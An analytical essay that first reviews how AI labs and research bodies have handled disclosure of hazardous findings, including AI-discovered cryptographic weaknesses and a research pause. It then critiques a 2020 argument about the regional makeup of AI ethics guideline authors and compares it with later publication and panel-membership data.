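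In its conclusion, the institute asks researchers and governments to argue publicly for norms, and suggests working with the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors. It also recommends paying more attention to how people use AI after its release, and cites Canadian standards that regulate use but not publication. Focusing on use would avoid much of the harm to openness, but it would come too late if a finding causes harm as soon as criminals read it.

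### What happened afterwards

The Partnership on AI issued its own six recommendations in a white paper in May 2021. A footnote lists the workshop with the institute among the Partnership's events and links to the institute's report. The workshop was therefore one source for the white paper, but the footnote doesn't identify which ideas came from it. Both organisations favour impact statements and flexible page limits, and both want review to take risk into account. NeurIPS had introduced its impact statement before the institute's report appeared, so the institute cannot take credit for it.

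The two differ most in their starting point. The Partnership considers it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible and would reserve measures such as redaction and staged release for rare cases. It suggests sorting AI research into risk levels like those used in biology laboratories, but proposes no numerical threshold.

AI companies now make some of the most consequential decisions themselves, without a journal or conference. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is a staged release like GPT-2's, except that it restricts particular abilities.

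Anthropic handled three sets of cryptographic findings differently in the same year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company's researchers published the details in July because neither attack affected any system in use.

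In November Anthropic had results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. It shared them with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack on the current standards needed vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. CIRG has 21 members and advises on how to disclose a broken cryptographic system. It resembles the institute's third-party panel, but Anthropic chose to consult its members, and they could only advise.

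Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes how rumours of a catastrophic break spread before publication despite private consultation with experts, and how the announcement of the review group added to the rumours. Knodel would have preferred everyone to wait for the findings.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This time they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. Because the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, the companies urge others to move to those standards and plan to finish their own move by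 mid-2027. The secrecy is meant to give people time to build a defence, a purpose that Whittlestone and Ovadya thought could justify it.

It also makes the findings harder to check. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and checking whether it recovers the keys. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof, and human experts often have to confirm that the proof states the right theorem. Cryptographers without access to the December findings cannot run the code or check a proof.

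The restrictions soon extended to research. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report of 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause work on breaking encryption, and a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. A pause leaves less to steal, but it also stops the companies from finding further weaknesses before an adversary does, which was Goldwasser's reason for opposing slower research.

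## The 2020 article on who writes global AI ethics guidelines

On 14 September 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society’s classic mistakes*, an opinion article by Heath and Abhishek Gupta. Companies and international organisations were issuing dozens of ethical guidelines for AI. A typical one asks developers to audit their systems regularly or to protect users' personal information, and few have the force of law. Gupta and Heath (2020) argue that guidelines meant for the whole world will fail if the people who write them come from only a few parts of it.

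### The argument

Gupta and Heath begin by writing that terms guidelines depend on, such as "fairness", "privacy" and "bias", mean different things in different places. People's expectations vary with their political, social and economic circumstances, they add, and the dangers of AI vary too. Hagerty and Rubinov had already made the point that the meanings of fairness and privacy vary by place in *Global AI Ethics* (2019), which reviewed more than 800 academic works on the social effects of AI and related technologies in five regions.

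In a hypothetical example, a guideline written in North America tells banks to check whether their lending software makes more mistakes about applicants of one race or sex than another. A bank in India could pass this check even if its software treated people worse because of their caste, which the guideline's writers never considered.

According to Gupta and Heath, too many advisory boards and expert panels consist mostly of people based in Europe or the United States, so the standards will reflect their view of the world. They warn that such standards will be "meaningless and ineffective" at best, and at worst will lead to more AI systems that repeat existing biases and ignore local cultures. The "classic mistake" of the title is the old pattern in which new technology benefits the West and brings inequality, political oppression and environmental damage to other places.

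The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. In the Indian example, the bank's check would miss discrimination by caste but could still catch discrimination against women, so a standard from a few regions can be incomplete but still useful. The premises do support the milder claim that the people who write it will overlook harms they have never encountered, which is reason enough to widen the membership.

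It is also unclear who speaks for a local culture. Hagerty and Rubinov stress that not all systems of values are equal. They describe a case from Saudi Arabia, where women needed a male guardian's consent to travel abroad and a government service texted the guardian when they travelled. The service suited the law and the officials who ran it, but some women protested. An adviser chosen by the government might have approved it as sensitive to local custom. Gupta and Heath want organisations to prioritise both low- and middle-income countries and historically marginalised people, but they do not discuss what to do when a country's representatives marginalise its people. One possible answer is Chinmayi Arun's proposal to use human rights law as a common standard, which Heath summarised the following year.

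### The figures

Gupta and Heath give three figures to show how concentrated AI research is:

- Authors in East Asia, North America or Europe wrote 86% of the papers published at AI conferences in 2018.
- North America accounted for 51% of the AI patents published that year.
- Fewer than 10% of the references in AI papers from the three regions were to papers "from another region".

They appear to have used the AI Index's annual collection of statistics, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), which has the same patent figure. The report attributes 33% of the conference papers to East Asia, 27% to North America and 26% to Europe, for a total of 86%.

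East Asia had the largest share of the three, so the 86% shows concentration in a few regions but not Western dominance. Gupta and Heath are inconsistent about this, first saying that global guidelines will reflect the views of North America and north-western Europe, and later adding East Asia. If seats on ethics councils followed research output, East Asians would be the largest group, so something else must help decide who gets a seat, such as where an organisation has its headquarters or whom its staff already know.

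The regions are also broad. "East Asia" in the AI Index includes the Pacific, and therefore middle-income countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines. India falls outside the 86%, although it produced more AI conference papers between 2015 and 2018 than any country except the United States and China. The AI Index's patent figure would have supported the article better, since applicants in high-income countries filed over 94% of AI patents.

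The claim about references is ambiguous. If "another region" means any region but the author's own, the claim is wrong. Among conference papers from 2014 to 2018, citations from one of the three regions to another made up about 46% of the world total, while citations within a region made up 41%. If it means a region outside the three, the claim is about right, because papers from the three received roughly 93% of citations. Researchers elsewhere wrote about 14% of the 2018 conference papers, so their work received fewer citations than their output would suggest.

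None of the three figures counts the authors of ethics guidelines. For that, Gupta and Heath rely on examples.

### Facebook, UNICEF and the consortium

The article's most serious example is Myanmar, where Facebook was slow to act in 2018 on misinformation that led to human rights abuses. According to Gupta and Heath, an assessment that Facebook paid for attributed this partly to the company's community guidelines and moderation policies, which did not address the country's political and social situation.

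Those were one company's rules about what users may post, so the case supports a claim about AI ethics guidelines only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because in both cases people far away write a general rule that others apply in a country the rule's writers do not know well. Hagerty and Rubinov also used social media as a stand-in for AI because they found so little research on AI's social effects. But Facebook might have done better with more staff who knew Myanmar, and a more varied panel at headquarters would not necessarily have provided them.

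The other two examples are about membership. The expert group advising UNICEF's AI for Children project had nobody from the Middle East, Africa or Asia, the regions where Gupta and Heath say children and young adults are most concentrated. The Global AI Ethics Consortium, then new, had no founding members representing universities or research centres in the Middle East, Africa or Latin America. Gupta and Heath call this omission a "stark example of colonial patterns" repeating themselves.

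Both are fair criticisms of bodies with global ambitions. But the article does not identify anything in UNICEF's guidance that an African or Asian adviser would have changed, or any harm that followed. Two groups out of dozens are also too few to show how common the problem was.

### The remedies and the institute's own record

Gupta and Heath ask companies to involve users from around the world in writing standards, and to learn how their policies work in different countries. They say that international organisations could invite many experts from underrepresented regions, but that many of these organisations do not seem to be trying very hard. They praise the Partnership on AI for recommending changes to visa laws so that researchers can travel more easily. Visa problems had repeatedly kept African scholars away from conferences in North America and Europe, according to Hagerty and Rubinov,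 and the organisers of one major AI conference planned their 2020 meeting for Addis Ababa for that reason. The article also praises Masakhane, a grassroots group of African researchers who work on machine translation for neglected languages.

They present these steps as an alternative to "ethics washing", which means professing ethical principles for appearance without changing what one does. Other critics had the same worry. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* dates the surge in AI guidelines to 2016 and suggests that fear of government regulation may have been one cause. An interviewee in Naked Capitalism's *Developing Industry Standards Won’t Give AI a Conscience* (2019) warned that "less scrupulous actors" could comply with vague rules and then sell questionable products under a seal of approval. Wider membership does not remove this danger, because a company could appoint advisers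 from every continent and ignore them, while their presence made the seal more convincing.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's own approach was to hold online meetups that anyone with an internet connection or a phone could join. Gupta and Heath mention a professor in Macau and a university student in Mumbai who took part. These examples show that people outside the West attended, but not how many, or whether their comments changed the institute's work. Lack of internet access is also a barrier. Hagerty and Rubinov cite an estimate that about 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet connection.

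The following month, in the foreword to the October issue, Danit Gal criticised the institute's own reports for focusing mostly on the West. She said everyone in the field knew about this bias but was not well equipped to address it. She also warned of ethics washing and "ethics dumping", which usually means moving practices that would be unacceptable at home to countries with weaker rules.

The October issue largely supports Gal's view. The news articles that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised came mostly from American and British outlets, above all *Wired*. Gupta admitted in his introduction that the field's discussions and solutions had centred on the West. The issue did include research on decolonial theory and on ubuntu, an African philosophy that defines people through their relationships, as a basis for governing AI.

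Gal's criticism weakens the institute as a model but does not refute the article, since an organisation can correctly identify a fault that it shares. The article describes the meetups as "a different approach" but does not mention that the institute's best-known publications had the same problem.

### Where AI research is done now

Stanford HAI, which now publishes the AI Index, has comparable regional figures for 2024. They come from a different database and include journals and other publications as well as conference papers. The database has no location for 37% of publications, so the 2024 shares below are percentages of the other 63%.

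| Region | AI conference papers, 2018 | AI publications of known origin, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 33% | 42% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 26% | 22% |
| North America | 27% | 13% |
| South Asia | almost 6% | 13% |
| All other regions | about 8% | 10% |

Because the source changed, only large differences are meaningful. The three regions that led in 2018 still have about 77% of publications, but South Asia has caught up with North America. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 2% and sub-Saharan Africa about 1%.

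The change in patents is greater. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%. American patents remain more influential by one measure, since they received 52% of the citations in later patents between 2010 and 2024, against 30% for Chinese ones. The article's claim that a few regions dominate AI research is therefore more accurate today than its emphasis on the West.

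### Who sits on the international panels

International bodies have changed more than the research has. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review evidence about the technology's opportunities and risks. The Secretary-General issued an open call for candidates that October, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. He chose 40 from more than 2,600, as he said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The number of candidates supports Gupta and Heath's view that organisations could find more people if they looked.

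Of the 40 members on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, 15 are from the UN's Western European and Others group, which for this purpose includes Canada, the United States, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Ten are from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean have 11 of the seats, though they produce about 3% of AI publications of known origin. One member is Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, a co-founder of Masakhane.

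The panel looks less varied by workplace, the test Gupta and Heath applied to the Global AI Ethics Consortium. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Researchers who work abroad can keep ties to home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso, and he told the research network AI4D that he was anchored in both places. Still, a few rich countries can employ a large share of a panel whose members come from many countries.

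The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, is a better test of whether a seat on a panel brings influence. Its expert advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, and from the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the report that this panel "provided technical feedback only", while the writers had full discretion over the content. Almost all the writers work at institutions in North America or Europe. None of the 24 senior advisers is listed at an African institution, and two are at Latin American ones.

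The writers also decided, after what they describe as extensive consultation, to limit the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems. They dropped bias and privacy, two of the three subjects that Gupta and Heath said mean different things in different places, and expected other bodies, including the UN panel, to deal with these wider concerns. The advisers had no power to prevent the change, though they may have agreed with it.

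Government nominees again raise the question of who speaks for a country. In July 2025, the Kenyan and Nigerian members listed by the *International AI Safety Report* both worked for government ministries. They could explain their governments' needs but might find it harder to criticise how those governments use AI.

Some people serve on both bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel, as is Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel. The two bodies therefore bring in fewer new people than their separate lists suggest. Both assess evidence rather than write ethics guidelines, so they are only an approximate test of the 2020 argument. The UN panel's first findings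 appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

### Should the builders agree first?

A critic could object that guidelines achieve nothing unless the companies and governments that build AI follow them. According to Stanford HAI, the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China produced 30, and no other country produced more than five. If those two countries agreed on a standard, it would protect users of most leading models, even in countries that had no part in writing it. A global body would take longer to agree, might settle for vague wording, and could lose the support of those two countries.

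The UN panel gives this objection some support. When the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States builds the most leading models, and it opposed the panel even though two of the members are American.

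However, narrower membership might not have helped. The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and the UN's mandate, not the number of panel members from developing countries. The United States also had a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel in July 2025 but is not listed in the 2026 edition, even though North Americans and Europeans wrote most of that report.

An agreement between the main AI builders would also leave them to decide which harms count. They have little commercial reason to look for problems in poorer countries, because they would lose few customers by ignoring complaints there. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries.

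Gupta and Heath concede part of the objection, writing that the AI community should agree on international definitions and concepts for ethical AI. They also consider the existing groups well-intentioned and their work worthwhile. They do not explain how a shared definition of fairness would fit with their claim that the word means different things in different places. One solution is to agree on the procedure and leave the details to people who know the country. A common rule could require the bank in the earlier example to test its software for discrimination against any group that faces it locally. People in India, for example, would then name caste.

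Gal's foreword suggests that this division of work is realistic. She counted more than 180 sets of AI ethics principles, found them largely repetitive, and saw clear agreement on some principles. The difficulty was putting them into practice. Some of the agreement may exist only because similar people wrote the documents, but developing countries have not asked for separate principles. In the debate on the UN panel, Uruguay's representative, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, recalled the bloc's call for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance.
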